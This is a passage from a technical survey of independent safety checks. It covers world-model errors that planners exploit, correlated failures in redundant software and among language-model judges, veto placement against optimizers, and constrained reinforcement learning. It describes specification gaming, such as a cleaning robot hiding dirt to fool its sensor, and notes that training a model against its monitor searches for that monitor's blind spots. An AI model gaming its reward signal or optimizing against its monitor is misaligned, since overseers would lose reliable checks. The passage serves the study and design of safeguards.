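Keeping a planner near the data is also not enough to stop it from exploiting errors in a world model. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a planner entirely on a world model's predictions and limited its actions to a range typical of the training data. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up a cube. When they examined the failures, they found that the world model predicted success for grasps that missed, because in its predictions the cube attached itself to the arm. A better search cannot correct this, since the plan succeeds in the model's predictions.

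Sommer and Schilling then ran the planner, retrained the world model on what happened, and retrained the planner on the new model. The success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one type of world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. The false grasps became much rarer but did not disappear. These were failures to complete a task, but a planner could exploit a false prediction of safety in the same way. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) finds that physically impossible predictions, such as a ball in the video game Pong teleporting back into play, are most common where data are scarce. It also describes world models that largely ignore the planned action, so their predictions look plausible but are little help in comparing plans.

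*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* tested errors in the predicate and the motion model separately. Its planner draws a batch of random plans, filters them by the constraints in order of priority, and draws the next batch around the best of those that remain. A simulated robot on a flat surface had to reach a goal without entering a round obstacle or leaving a square workspace. The table gives the results over five runs, in the simulation's units of distance. A negative clearance means the robot entered the obstacle.

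| Information available to the planner | Closest approach to the goal | Smallest clearance from the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.21 | −0.85 |
| Exact distances | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Distances learned by a network | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Network trained on only half the workspace | 3.31 | 0.61 |
| Exact distances plus random errors | 3.94 | 1.00 |
| Exact distances, but an 80% error in the motion model's speed | 0.23 | −0.27 |

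The planner was overcautious with both faulty distance sources, even though one was a network working far from its training data. Only the error in the motion model caused violations, in three of the five runs, and in those runs the distance measurements were exact. This is evidence against the simple form of the claim, that the optimizer exploits any error in a built-in predicate.

One likely reason for the caution is that a plan has to pass the check at every step. If a plan has eight steps equally far from the obstacle, and each distance measurement has an independent error with the test's standard deviation of 0.35, the lowest measurement will be about 0.5 too low on average. Noise then makes safe plans look unsafe more often than it makes unsafe plans look safe. The planner also left a clearance of 0.67 when it had exact distances, so moderately overestimating the distance would have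 done no harm. Errors in the learned constraint were harmful in the experiments by Thind and colleagues, where that constraint was active at most of the chosen solutions.

A harder task in the same study, pushing a block past an obstacle, had mixed results. The planner used learned models of both the motion and the constraints, so the test can't separate their effects. When avoiding the obstacle had priority over staying in a lane, the robot was in the forbidden zone 10.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it had exact information. When the lane had priority, lane violations fell from 10.3% to 3.2%. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that errors in a world model can make a safety filter either too cautious or overconfident.

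### Constraints learned from another system

Engineers can also infer a constraint from demonstrations, as Qiu and colleagues did by finding where an expert's path touched an unknown boundary. Qadri and colleagues asked what such methods recover. Suppose an expert drives a car through a forest without hitting a tree. The failure set is the set of states in which the car has already hit a tree. A car speeding toward a tree two meters away has not failed yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. The backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which failure is inevitable, including the failure set.

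A careful driver never enters the tube, because every path from there leads to a crash. So Qadri and colleagues prove that telling the driver to avoid the whole tube has the same optimal solutions as telling the driver to avoid only the crash itself. Safe demonstrations alone therefore can't reveal which of the two sets the driver was avoiding. A method that forbids whatever a good driver could have gained from doing but never did will recover the tube. The proof assumes a perfect learning algorithm and demonstrations that cover every safe state.

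The researchers tested this with about 200 demonstrations for each of two simulated cars driving around a round obstacle. One car could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. For each car, the learned constraint resembled the tube that a standard numerical method computed, and the less agile car had the larger tube. The learned constraint contained errors, which they attribute to gaps in the demonstrations.

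The size of the tube depends on how a system moves, so a constraint learned from one robot may be wrong for another. Suppose a light delivery robot can brake at 2 meters per second squared. At 2 meters per second it needs 1 meter to stop, so its demonstrations never show it moving toward a wall at that speed from less than 1 meter away. A heavily loaded robot that brakes at 0.5 meters per second squared needs 4 meters. If engineers reuse the learned constraint to check the loaded robot's current state, the check will accept 2 meters per second at 3 meters from the wall, where the robot can no longer stop in time.

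Reuse is safer if the planner looks far enough ahead with a correct model of the new robot, because it can then predict that the loaded robot will enter the forbidden region unless the robot brakes early. Qadri and colleagues find that the result is usually excessive caution. The loaded robot would avoid every state from which it could not stay out of the light robot's tube, including some from which it could still avoid the wall. This does not happen if the first robot is so agile that its tube is no larger than the failure set. Conversely, a constraint learned from the loaded robot would make the light one stay 4 meters from the wall when 1 is enough, and in a small room it might leave no permitted route.

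As future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. A state from which one robot cannot avoid a crash may be harmless for a more agile one, so the states common to every robot's tube should approximate the failure set. Engineers could then compute the tube for a new robot from that set and the robot's own dynamics.

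## How much protection does an independent check add?

The hospital robot's distance rule accepts a route over the top step of the stairwell. A second check between the planner and the motors can still stop the robot, but only if it works where the distance rule fails. Engineers in computer security, chemical processing, nuclear power and flight control have all had to work out how to build a second check that works when the first one fails.

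### What engineers require of a separate safeguard

Since the early 1970s, computer security has had the idea of a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to read or change data against that program's permissions. Programs must not be able to tamper with the monitor or bypass it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. The rule that every request must be checked, called complete mediation, applies during start-up, maintenance and recovery as well as normal operation. Engineers who follow it are also wary of reusing an earlier result to save time, because the permissions may have changed. A robot has the same problem if its check approves a route only once and a child then steps into the corridor.

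A reference monitor on the robot would be a small program that checks every motor command against a set of rules. It would guarantee that the robot obeys those rules, but without a rule about stairs, it would still let the robot drive down them.

Security engineers also assume that attackers know how a mechanism works, since secrets about a widely used system tend to get out. This advice suits mechanisms that engineers can verify, because an attacker gains nothing by studying a small program that has no flaws. A held-out check looks fragile by this standard, because part of its value comes from the optimizer having no information about its errors. If the check is a learned predicate, it has flaws that nobody has located, so it matters a great deal whether a search can query it.

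In a chemical plant, engineers list the layers of protection between a fault and an accident and estimate how often each one fails. Suppose the cooling fails once in ten years, an operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown system fails one time in a hundred. Multiplying these gives one accident in 10,000 years. The international safety standard for such plants requires engineers to assess whether the layers could fail together, for example because the same deposits plug both a sensor and a relief valve. They must consider whether the layers are independent, different in design and physically apart.

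The standard also limits how much risk reduction engineers can claim for the ordinary control system, which runs the plant. They can assume a factor of 10 at most, unless they build the system to the stricter rules for safety systems. One reason is that a fault in the control system may start the accident. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, from a process-safety consultancy, explains that engineers can count the control system at most twice in one accident scenario, and that a second controller on hot standby is not redundancy. The standby takes over if the hardware breaks, but it normally runs the same program with the same mistakes.

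A planner with a built-in constraint resembles that control system because it pursues the objective, keeps within limits, and may itself cause the accident. Process engineers accept limits in the control system but don't give them much credit when they calculate the risk.

The International Atomic Energy Agency describes defense in depth for nuclear plants as five levels. The first prevents faults, and the second detects and controls abnormal operation. The third controls the accidents that the designers planned for, the fourth limits the damage from worse ones, and the fifth protects people outside the plant from released radioactivity. Each level after the first is designed on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed.

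The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, applies similar thinking to control software. A complex, high-performance controller runs the system while a simple, verified controller stands by. The system switches to the simple controller when it is about to leave the region from which that controller can recover. On the hospital robot, the simple controller might only brake, so the switch would happen while the robot could still stop in time. The system then stays safe however many mistakes the complex controller contains, as long as the switching rule, the simple controller and their sensor data are correct.

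### When failure probabilities multiply

If two checks miss fractions q₁ and q₂ of unsafe plans, the fraction that both miss is

q₁ × (the chance that the second check misses a plan the first has missed).

If two checks miss an unsafe plan with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the probability that both miss it is q₁q₂ only if getting past the first check makes a plan no more likely to get past the second. Two checks that each miss 1% of unsafe plans together miss 0.01% if their errors are unrelated, and 1% if they miss the same plans.

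The beta-factor model covers the cases in between. It assumes that a fraction β of each check's failures have a common cause that disables both checks, and that the rest are independent. If each check fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is

βq + [(1 − β)q]².

With q = 1% and β = 10%, both checks fail together 0.108% of the time, about eleven times as often as they would if they were independent. Even with β at only 1%, they fail together about twice as often as independent checks would. Adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps, because it doesn't reduce βq, the rate of failures from the common cause. A third check with the same 10% common cause lowers the joint failure rate only from 0.108% to 0.100%.

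Researchers often report a correlation ρ between two checks' errors instead of β. For two checks with the same miss rate q, the chance that both miss is q² + ρq(1 − q), so when q is small, ρ has almost the same effect as β.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to methods for keeping AI systems from causing harm. It compares seven methods across seven conditions under which they might fail, because combining methods that all fail under the same conditions gives no more protection than using one alone.

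### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the majority answer is used. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program.

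The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random cases and checked the answers against a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that independent failures would have produced only 127 such cases. On two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed at once.

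About half of the faults involved more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis all of those shared faults involved students from both universities. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. Because the rest of their code differed, one version failed 231 times for this reason and another failed 37 times. The first version also failed in all 37 of those cases.

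Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says these critics made inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson concluded only that, for the problem they studied, the failures were not independent, so calculations that assume independence overstate reliability. They added that N-version programming might still reach a required reliability with more versions.

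A simple theory explains why people who never communicate make the same mistakes. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x, so that θ measures how difficult each input is. Two versions written separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction if versions fail independently. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose half of all programmers make a mistake on the same 1% of inputs and nobody makes one on the rest. On average, a version then fails on 0.5% of inputs and two versions fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times the 0.0025% expected if failures were independent.

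Eckhardt and Lee published this result in 1985. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, extends it to versions that teams develop by different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under methods A and B, the probability that both versions fail is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other, and the versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. For the hospital robot, a second camera program written by another team probably has trouble with the same dark corridors and reflective floors as the first. A laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive bumper has trouble in different cases, so it is a better second check even if it is less accurate overall.

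*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used 23 models in five coding tools and three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts, and 48 of these passed the 200 tests. If the versions had failed independently, about 115 shared failures would have been expected in a million cases, but there were 429. The most common fault was in the check for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can contain them if the triangle they form is long and flat.

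Changing the language or tool often made no difference. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. Discarding the worst version, which failed 10,469 times, would have achieved most of the reduction in the average, since the other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures. Voting works well against a fault that only one version has, but it can't remove a fault that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

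Ordinary testing can measure whether safeguards fail independently only when failures are fairly common. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. To show that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to test them for more than a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. For the most critical systems, the case for independence therefore has to come from how the safeguards work.

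### Mistakes that language models share

AI developers often have one language model check another's work, and choose a checker from a different company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When one model graded the others, it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

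Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among judges, which are models that pick the better of two answers. Three frontier judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many errors a second judge would catch. If each judge is wrong 8% of the time and the correlation is 0.56, the second judge repeats about 60% of the first one's errors and catches the other 40%. Hossain and colleagues also tested smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These were right only about two-thirds of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the frontier judges. By the same arithmetic, a small judge repeats about 45% of a frontier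 judge's errors and catches 55%. The weaker model is therefore the better second check for catching errors, although it would also raise a false alarm on about a third of the cases the frontier judge got right.

A common summary of such correlations is the effective number of independent judges, which is n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] for n judges with correlation ρ. This number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many judges there are, so a correlation of 0.56 limits it to about 1.8. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations for three models' forecasts on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

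| Group | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three frontier judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Thirty estimates from different small models (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Three models' forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

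With a different formula, *Hidden Clones* (2026) finds that 17 models that answer questions about images are worth fewer than three independent voters.

The effective number describes how much evidence a group provides, but it doesn't predict how accurate its vote will be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer and outvoted any that were right. Hossain and colleagues tested judges on 300 pairs of answers from a safety-training dataset. The three frontier judges averaged 71%, but their majority vote was right 68% of the time. A mixed group of 11 frontier and small judges averaged only 67%, but its vote was right 71% of the time.

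At least one result is an exception to the pattern. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how models' answers deviated across 62 tasks. Most of the leading models deviated in nearly the same way, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. In the forecasting study, other versions of Claude and Gemini had an error correlation of 0.74. Two models may thus be nearly independent on one task and close to duplicates on another, so developers need to measure shared errors on the task where they will use the check.

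When there are three or more checks, measuring them in pairs also isn't enough to show how often they all miss the same plan. Suppose checks A and B each miss half of a set of difficult plans, independently of each other. If check C misses a plan whenever exactly one of A and B does, no plan gets past all three. If C instead misses a plan whenever A and B both miss it or both catch it, a quarter of the plans get past all three. Every pair of checks is independent in both cases, yet three mutually independent checks would all miss one plan in eight.

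In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves the general result and finds a gap of this kind in practice. In one test, all 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, while a statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on 17 problems, but it measures the rate that matters for a series of vetoes, since an unsafe plan goes ahead only if every check misses it.

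All of these studies used questions chosen without regard to the models' weaknesses. An optimizer that searches against one check will deliver plans that the check wrongly passes, so a second check will receive many more plans whose flaws both checks tend to miss.

### Two checks and a search

The effect of the search is easy to calculate if the checks are independent. Suppose the hospital robot's planner chooses among 1,000 plans, 100 of which are unsafe. Every unsafe plan outscores every safe one, perhaps because the unsafe routes are shortcuts. Each of two checks misses 1% of the unsafe plans and accepts all the safe ones.

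The first check catches 99% of unsafe plans. If the planner uses only this check, as a constraint, the probability that it rejects all 100 unsafe plans is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In the other 63% of cases, at least one unsafe plan passes, and the planner chooses an unsafe plan because it outscores the safe ones.

Engineers can add the second check as a single veto on the chosen plan. The veto misses 1% of unsafe choices, so the robot carries out an unsafe plan 0.63% of the time. Alternatively, they can build the second check into the planner, which then chooses the best plan that both checks accept. An unsafe plan passes both checks with probability 0.01%, so the chance that at least one of the 100 passes both is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 1.0%.

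At this size the two designs are not far apart. The difference depends on how many plans the optimizer can search, if a tenth of them are always unsafe:

| Plans searched | One built-in check | Second check as a single veto | Both checks built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6% | 0.096% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 1.0% | 63% |

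With N unsafe plans and miss rates q₁ and q₂, the probability that an unsafe plan gets past the single veto is [1 − (1 − q₁)ᴺ]q₂, which never exceeds q₂. With both checks built into the optimizer, the probability is 1 − (1 − q₁q₂)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows. If N is so small that the first check probably catches every unsafe plan, both formulas give about Nq₁q₂, and the placement of the second check hardly matters.

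The veto adds protection but can leave the robot without a plan. With 1,000 plans, the second check vetoes the planner's choice 63% of the time. With both checks built into the planner, the robot always has a plan, and the plan is safe 99% of the time. An engineer whose robot keeps standing still will want to let the planner try again after a veto. But if the planner moves to its next-best plan after every veto, it ends up with the best plan that both checks accept. It would have chosen the same plan with both checks built in, so the risk of an unsafe plan is 1.0% with 1,000 plans and 63% with 100,000.

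Limiting the number of attempts keeps most of the benefit. In the search over 100,000 plans, three attempts raise the risk from 1.0% to 3.0%, and ten raise it to 9.6%. Once the robot reaches the limit, it needs a fallback, such as waiting for a nurse. Attempts count even if they are months apart. Engineers who adjust the planner after each veto until the vetoes stop are also searching against the second check, and so are developers who train a language model against its monitor.

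Shared blind spots also reduce the protection. If the second check misses the same plans as the first, the veto never stops an unsafe choice, and the risk goes back to 63%. If the checks share only a tenth of their failures, as in the beta-factor example, the second check misses 10.8% of the unsafe plans that get past the first. With 1,000 plans, the risk is then 6.9% with the single veto, instead of 0.63%, and 10% with two built-in checks. Keeping the second check out of the search still caps the risk as the search grows, but at 10.8% instead of 1%.

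The example makes the search look more dangerous than it often is by assuming that safety always conflicts with speed and that the check can fail independently on each unsafe plan. A real check usually gives the same result for near-identical routes. If the 100 unsafe plans form ten groups of ten similar ones, the first check has only ten independent chances to fail, and an unsafe plan gets through 9.6% of the time instead of 63%.

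### The case against redundancy

In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. He was writing about proposals to add guards at nuclear sites, and described three ways redundancy can backfire.

First, every added component can fail in ways that cause new accidents. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Guards pose a similar problem because any of them might help a thief. If each guard has a 1% chance of being disloyal, a team of ten has a 9.6% chance of including at least one disloyal guard.

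Second, people relax when they know somebody else is also checking. Suppose a careful reviewer alone misses 10% of unsafe plans. Two equally careful and independent reviewers would miss 1%. But if each relies on the other and starts to miss 40%, together they miss 16%, which is more than the one careful reviewer would miss.

Third, organizations may use the added safety to take more risk. In the example with 1,000 plans, the second check reduces unsafe choices by a factor of 100. If a hospital responded by sending robots on 100 times as many such deliveries, it would have as many accidents as before.

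How far the first objection applies depends on what the added component can do. Unlike a guard with keys to the vault, a check that can only veto cannot start the robot's motors or choose its route. It can still cause harm by stopping the robot at the wrong moment, for example in the path of an emergency team, so a veto needs a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that had such a state. It ran two programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, but the Airbus A310 had backup procedures that allowed the crew to fly on and land if a disagreement between two programs disconnected the control system for the slats and flaps.

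People may become less careful about maintaining software checks, and a held-out veto gives some protection against this. If the built-in check in the example deteriorates until it misses 10% of unsafe plans instead of 1%, the planner almost always chooses an unsafe plan, but the veto still keeps the final risk at 1.0%. The veto also rejects more plans, so engineers who keep a record of vetoes can notice that the built-in check has deteriorated. Neglecting the veto is more dangerous. If its miss rate rises from 1% to 20% instead, unsafe plans go ahead 13% of the time, and there is no later check to reveal the change. Engineers can find such a decline before an accident only by regularly testing the veto with plans they know to be unsafe.

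## What does safe reinforcement learning show?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a safety rule to training, usually as a built-in check that scores everything the policy does. Most of this work takes place in simulators, which can count every violation, so it can provide evidence on whether policies tend to operate close to a safety limit and whether errors in the rule let them earn more reward.

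### A limit on average cost

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step t, the policy π observes a state sₜ and picks an action aₜ. It receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and a cost c(sₜ, aₜ), and the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The cost is the safety rule in numerical form. For the hospital robot, it might be 1 for every second spent within a meter of a person. The task is to

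maximize J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, d is the cost limit, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The examples below leave out γ for simplicity.

Many methods enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on each unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps:

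1. Adjust the policy to increase J_R − λJ_C.
2. Measure the policy's cost and change the price to λ + η(J_C − d), or to zero if that is negative. The number η sets how fast the price moves.

Suppose the robot's return is 10C − 0.1C² when its average cost is C, because passing closer to people saves time up to a point. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the best policy has a cost of 50 − 5λ. With a limit of 25 and a step size of η = 0.04, the penalty starts at 0 and rises to 1, 1.8 and 2.44, while the cost falls from 50 to 45, 41 and 37.8. Training settles at a penalty of 5 and a cost of exactly 25. If the cost dropped to 20, the penalty would fall and the policy would take on more cost again. Training therefore pushes the policy to use all the cost the limit allows, unless further cost would not raise the return even with a penalty of zero.

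A limit on the average also permits rare but severe violations. Suppose an episode, meaning one run of the task, lasts 1,000 steps, and the constraint allows an average of 25 violating steps per episode. One policy violates the rule for 25 steps in every episode. Another is safe in 39 episodes out of 40 but violates the rule at every step of the fortieth. Both average 25 violating steps per episode, so both satisfy the constraint, and the multiplier penalizes them equally.

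Researchers often test these methods on tasks descended from Safety Gym, a 2019 collection in which simulated robots navigate around hazards. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compares twelve methods on nine such tasks, all with a limit of 25. In four tasks, a simple robot or a car has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding unsafe areas. In the other five, simulated bodies such as an ant or a humanoid have to move forward without going too fast. The table compares PPO-Lag, a standard method that uses a Lagrange multiplier, with the paper's new method, also called CSPO. Recovery time is the average number of training rounds (epochs) a policy needed to get back within the limit after exceeding it.

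| Task | Final cost, PPO-Lag | Final cost, CSPO | Recovery time, PPO-Lag | Recovery time, CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 22.0 | 23.7 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| PointButton | 24.1 | 24.4 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| CarGoal | 26.8 | 24.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| CarButton | 25.8 | 23.4 | 11.8 | 4.5 |
| Ant | 24.3 | 24.5 | 14.0 | 5.2 |
| Humanoid | 25.5 | 18.0 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 24.6 | 15.5 | 26.3 | 8.2 |
| Hopper | 22.6 | 7.1 | 20.7 | 2.3 |
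| Swimmer | 30.5 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 4.4 |

PPO-Lag's final costs average 25.1, and on eight of the nine tasks they are within 3 units of the limit. This is good evidence that training with a multiplier brings policies to the boundary. On the last four tasks, however, CSPO finished well below the limit and still earned a higher average return than PPO-Lag. PPO-Lag's policies on those tasks may therefore have been near the limit because of how the multiplier works, not because the tasks rewarded risk.

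### Instability near the limit

The multiplier can overshoot. If η is 0.3 in the robot example instead of 0.04, the cost goes from 50 to 12.5, then 31.3, then 21.9, crossing the limit each time before it settles. If η is 0.4, the cost swings between 50 and 0 forever. Real training adds a delay, because the policy needs many updates to respond to a change in the multiplier. The multiplier may be too high by the time the policy becomes safe, and the policy may be violating the limit again by the time the multiplier comes down.

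Some methods replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that existing penalties make training abrupt because they start only after a violation. Until then the policy has no reason to keep its distance. Their example is a robot whose shortest route to its goal passes dangerously close to a pond. If x is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, their penalty is

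x when x ≥ 0, and α(exp(x/α) − 1) when x < 0.

Below the limit this is negative, so it acts as a bonus. The constant α sets how far below the limit the bonus keeps growing. At the limit, reducing the cost by one unit is worth as much as it is during a violation. At a distance α below the limit it is worth 37% as much, and at 3α only 5%. The bonus therefore rewards the policy for slowing down before it crosses the limit, but adds little for making such a wide detour around the pond that it never reaches the goal.

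CSPO keeps the multiplier λ and adds an immediate correction during violations, so the penalty weight becomes λ + αg/‖∇g‖². Here g is the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit, ∇g is the slope of g with respect to the policy's parameters, and α is now a setting between 0 and 1. The correction gets smaller as the slope gets steeper, because a small change to the policy is then enough to restore safety and a larger one could overshoot.

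CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lag on all nine tasks. It also had fewer violations on seven of them, including PointGoal (66 against 112), but more on PointButton. Its correction disappears once the policy is within the limit, so Belouadah and colleagues can prove that the constrained problem keeps the same solutions, including any at the boundary. On the four navigation tasks, CSPO's final costs were between 23.4 and 24.4, so the policies had become steadier but still ended just under the cost limit.

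### Cost estimates that are too low

The policy chooses actions based on how much cost is expected to follow. A second network, the critic, learns to predict that cost from experience. Its predictions contain errors, and Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that training turns these errors into a consistent bias.

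Suppose the robot can move in four directions, each with a true cost of 10. Each estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, independently of the others. A policy that minimizes cost picks the lowest estimate, which is on average 0.44 below the true cost because of the optimizer's curse. The error also builds up, because the critic bases its estimate for each step on its estimate for the next. After ten steps the total error is about 4.4, so a true cost of 10 is estimated as 5.6. Actions that earn a high reward but break the limit can then appear safe.

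The researchers measured the bias in two existing methods: CPO, which limits how far the policy can move in each update, and PID Lagrangian, which steadies the multiplier. They compared the critic's estimates with the actual cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes with the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low during training in several tasks.

Their correction, MICE, stores unsafe states that the policy has recently visited and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. It adjusts the extra cost according to how wrong the critic's estimates have been. The researchers tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits, using a cost limit of 25 and six training runs per method. They mainly compared it with PID Lagrangian, CUP, Sauté and Simmer. Sauté and Simmer track how much of the cost limit is left within an episode and aim never to exceed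 it, so they don't allow a policy to offset one very unsafe episode with many safe ones.

With MICE, the critic's bias was close to zero. The policies violated the limit less than those of the comparison methods on the navigation tasks, and never violated it during training on the running tasks. Their returns were mostly similar to or better than those of the other methods. The paper plots the violations as curves without totals, so the improvement is hard to quantify.

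It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from removing the bias. The extra cost near known dangers also acts as a safety margin, and in the paper's worst-case bound it directly lowers the permitted cost. To test whether general caution would work as well, Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Returns fell, and the policy violated the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. Raising every estimate by the same amount therefore did not work as well as raising the estimates near known dangers. In another test, they trained two critics and used the higher estimate, which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

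### When the cost function itself is wrong

In these benchmarks, the simulator always returns the true cost of each step. If the critic underestimates the danger of a state and the policy visits it, the critic can learn from the cost returned. Experience does not correct an error in the cost function itself. If the hospital robot's cost function omits stairs, the critic will not learn to predict a cost for falling down them, however often the robot falls.

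*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example of a rule with a known error. A cleaning robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, or hide it under a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, so hiding dirt earns as much as removing it. After 500 training episodes, the robot's final policy hid two pieces of dirt and delivered none, scoring 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor.

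Osei then added a cost of 1 for each piece of dirt the robot hid and another for ending an episode while still carrying dirt. With a fixed multiplier of 2, hiding a piece of dirt gained 1 point and lost 2. The retrained robot hid nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Its sensor score was again 23, so the sensor could not distinguish this policy from the old one.

Half of each training batch was recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning, which contributed to the improvement along with the cost. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance slipped back toward its original level. The final policy still used one of the known tricks, although Osei describes it as free of them. Its total cost was 1 and it hid no dirt, which means it ended the episode holding a piece it had picked up but never delivered.

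For this grid, Osei proves an exact relationship:

gain in sensor score = pieces delivered + total cost.

A square can stop looking dirty in only three ways: the robot hides the dirt, delivers it, or picks it up and keeps it. So if engineers can enforce a hard cap of K on the cost, the number of pieces delivered is at least the gain in sensor score minus K.

This guarantee holds only if the list of exploits is complete. Suppose the robot could also turn the sensor to face a clean wall. The score would rise by 4 with no deliveries and no cost, so the equation would no longer hold and the cap would not prevent the exploit. Penalizing the robot for hiding dirt under the rug would even make turning the sensor more attractive by comparison. The experiment shows that a cost term can suppress an exploit its designer knows about, but it doesn't test the term against unknown ones.

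### Training on a learned constraint

An unknown error is more likely when the constraint is a learned model. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) infers constraints from expert demonstrations, as Qiu and colleagues did, but without being given a model of how the robot moves. Its method, CF-KKT, randomly changes an expert's actions and uses a learned motion model to predict the results. If a changed path would have received a higher reward than the expert's, the method labels it unsafe. This label is strictly valid only if the expert is optimal and the predictions are correct.

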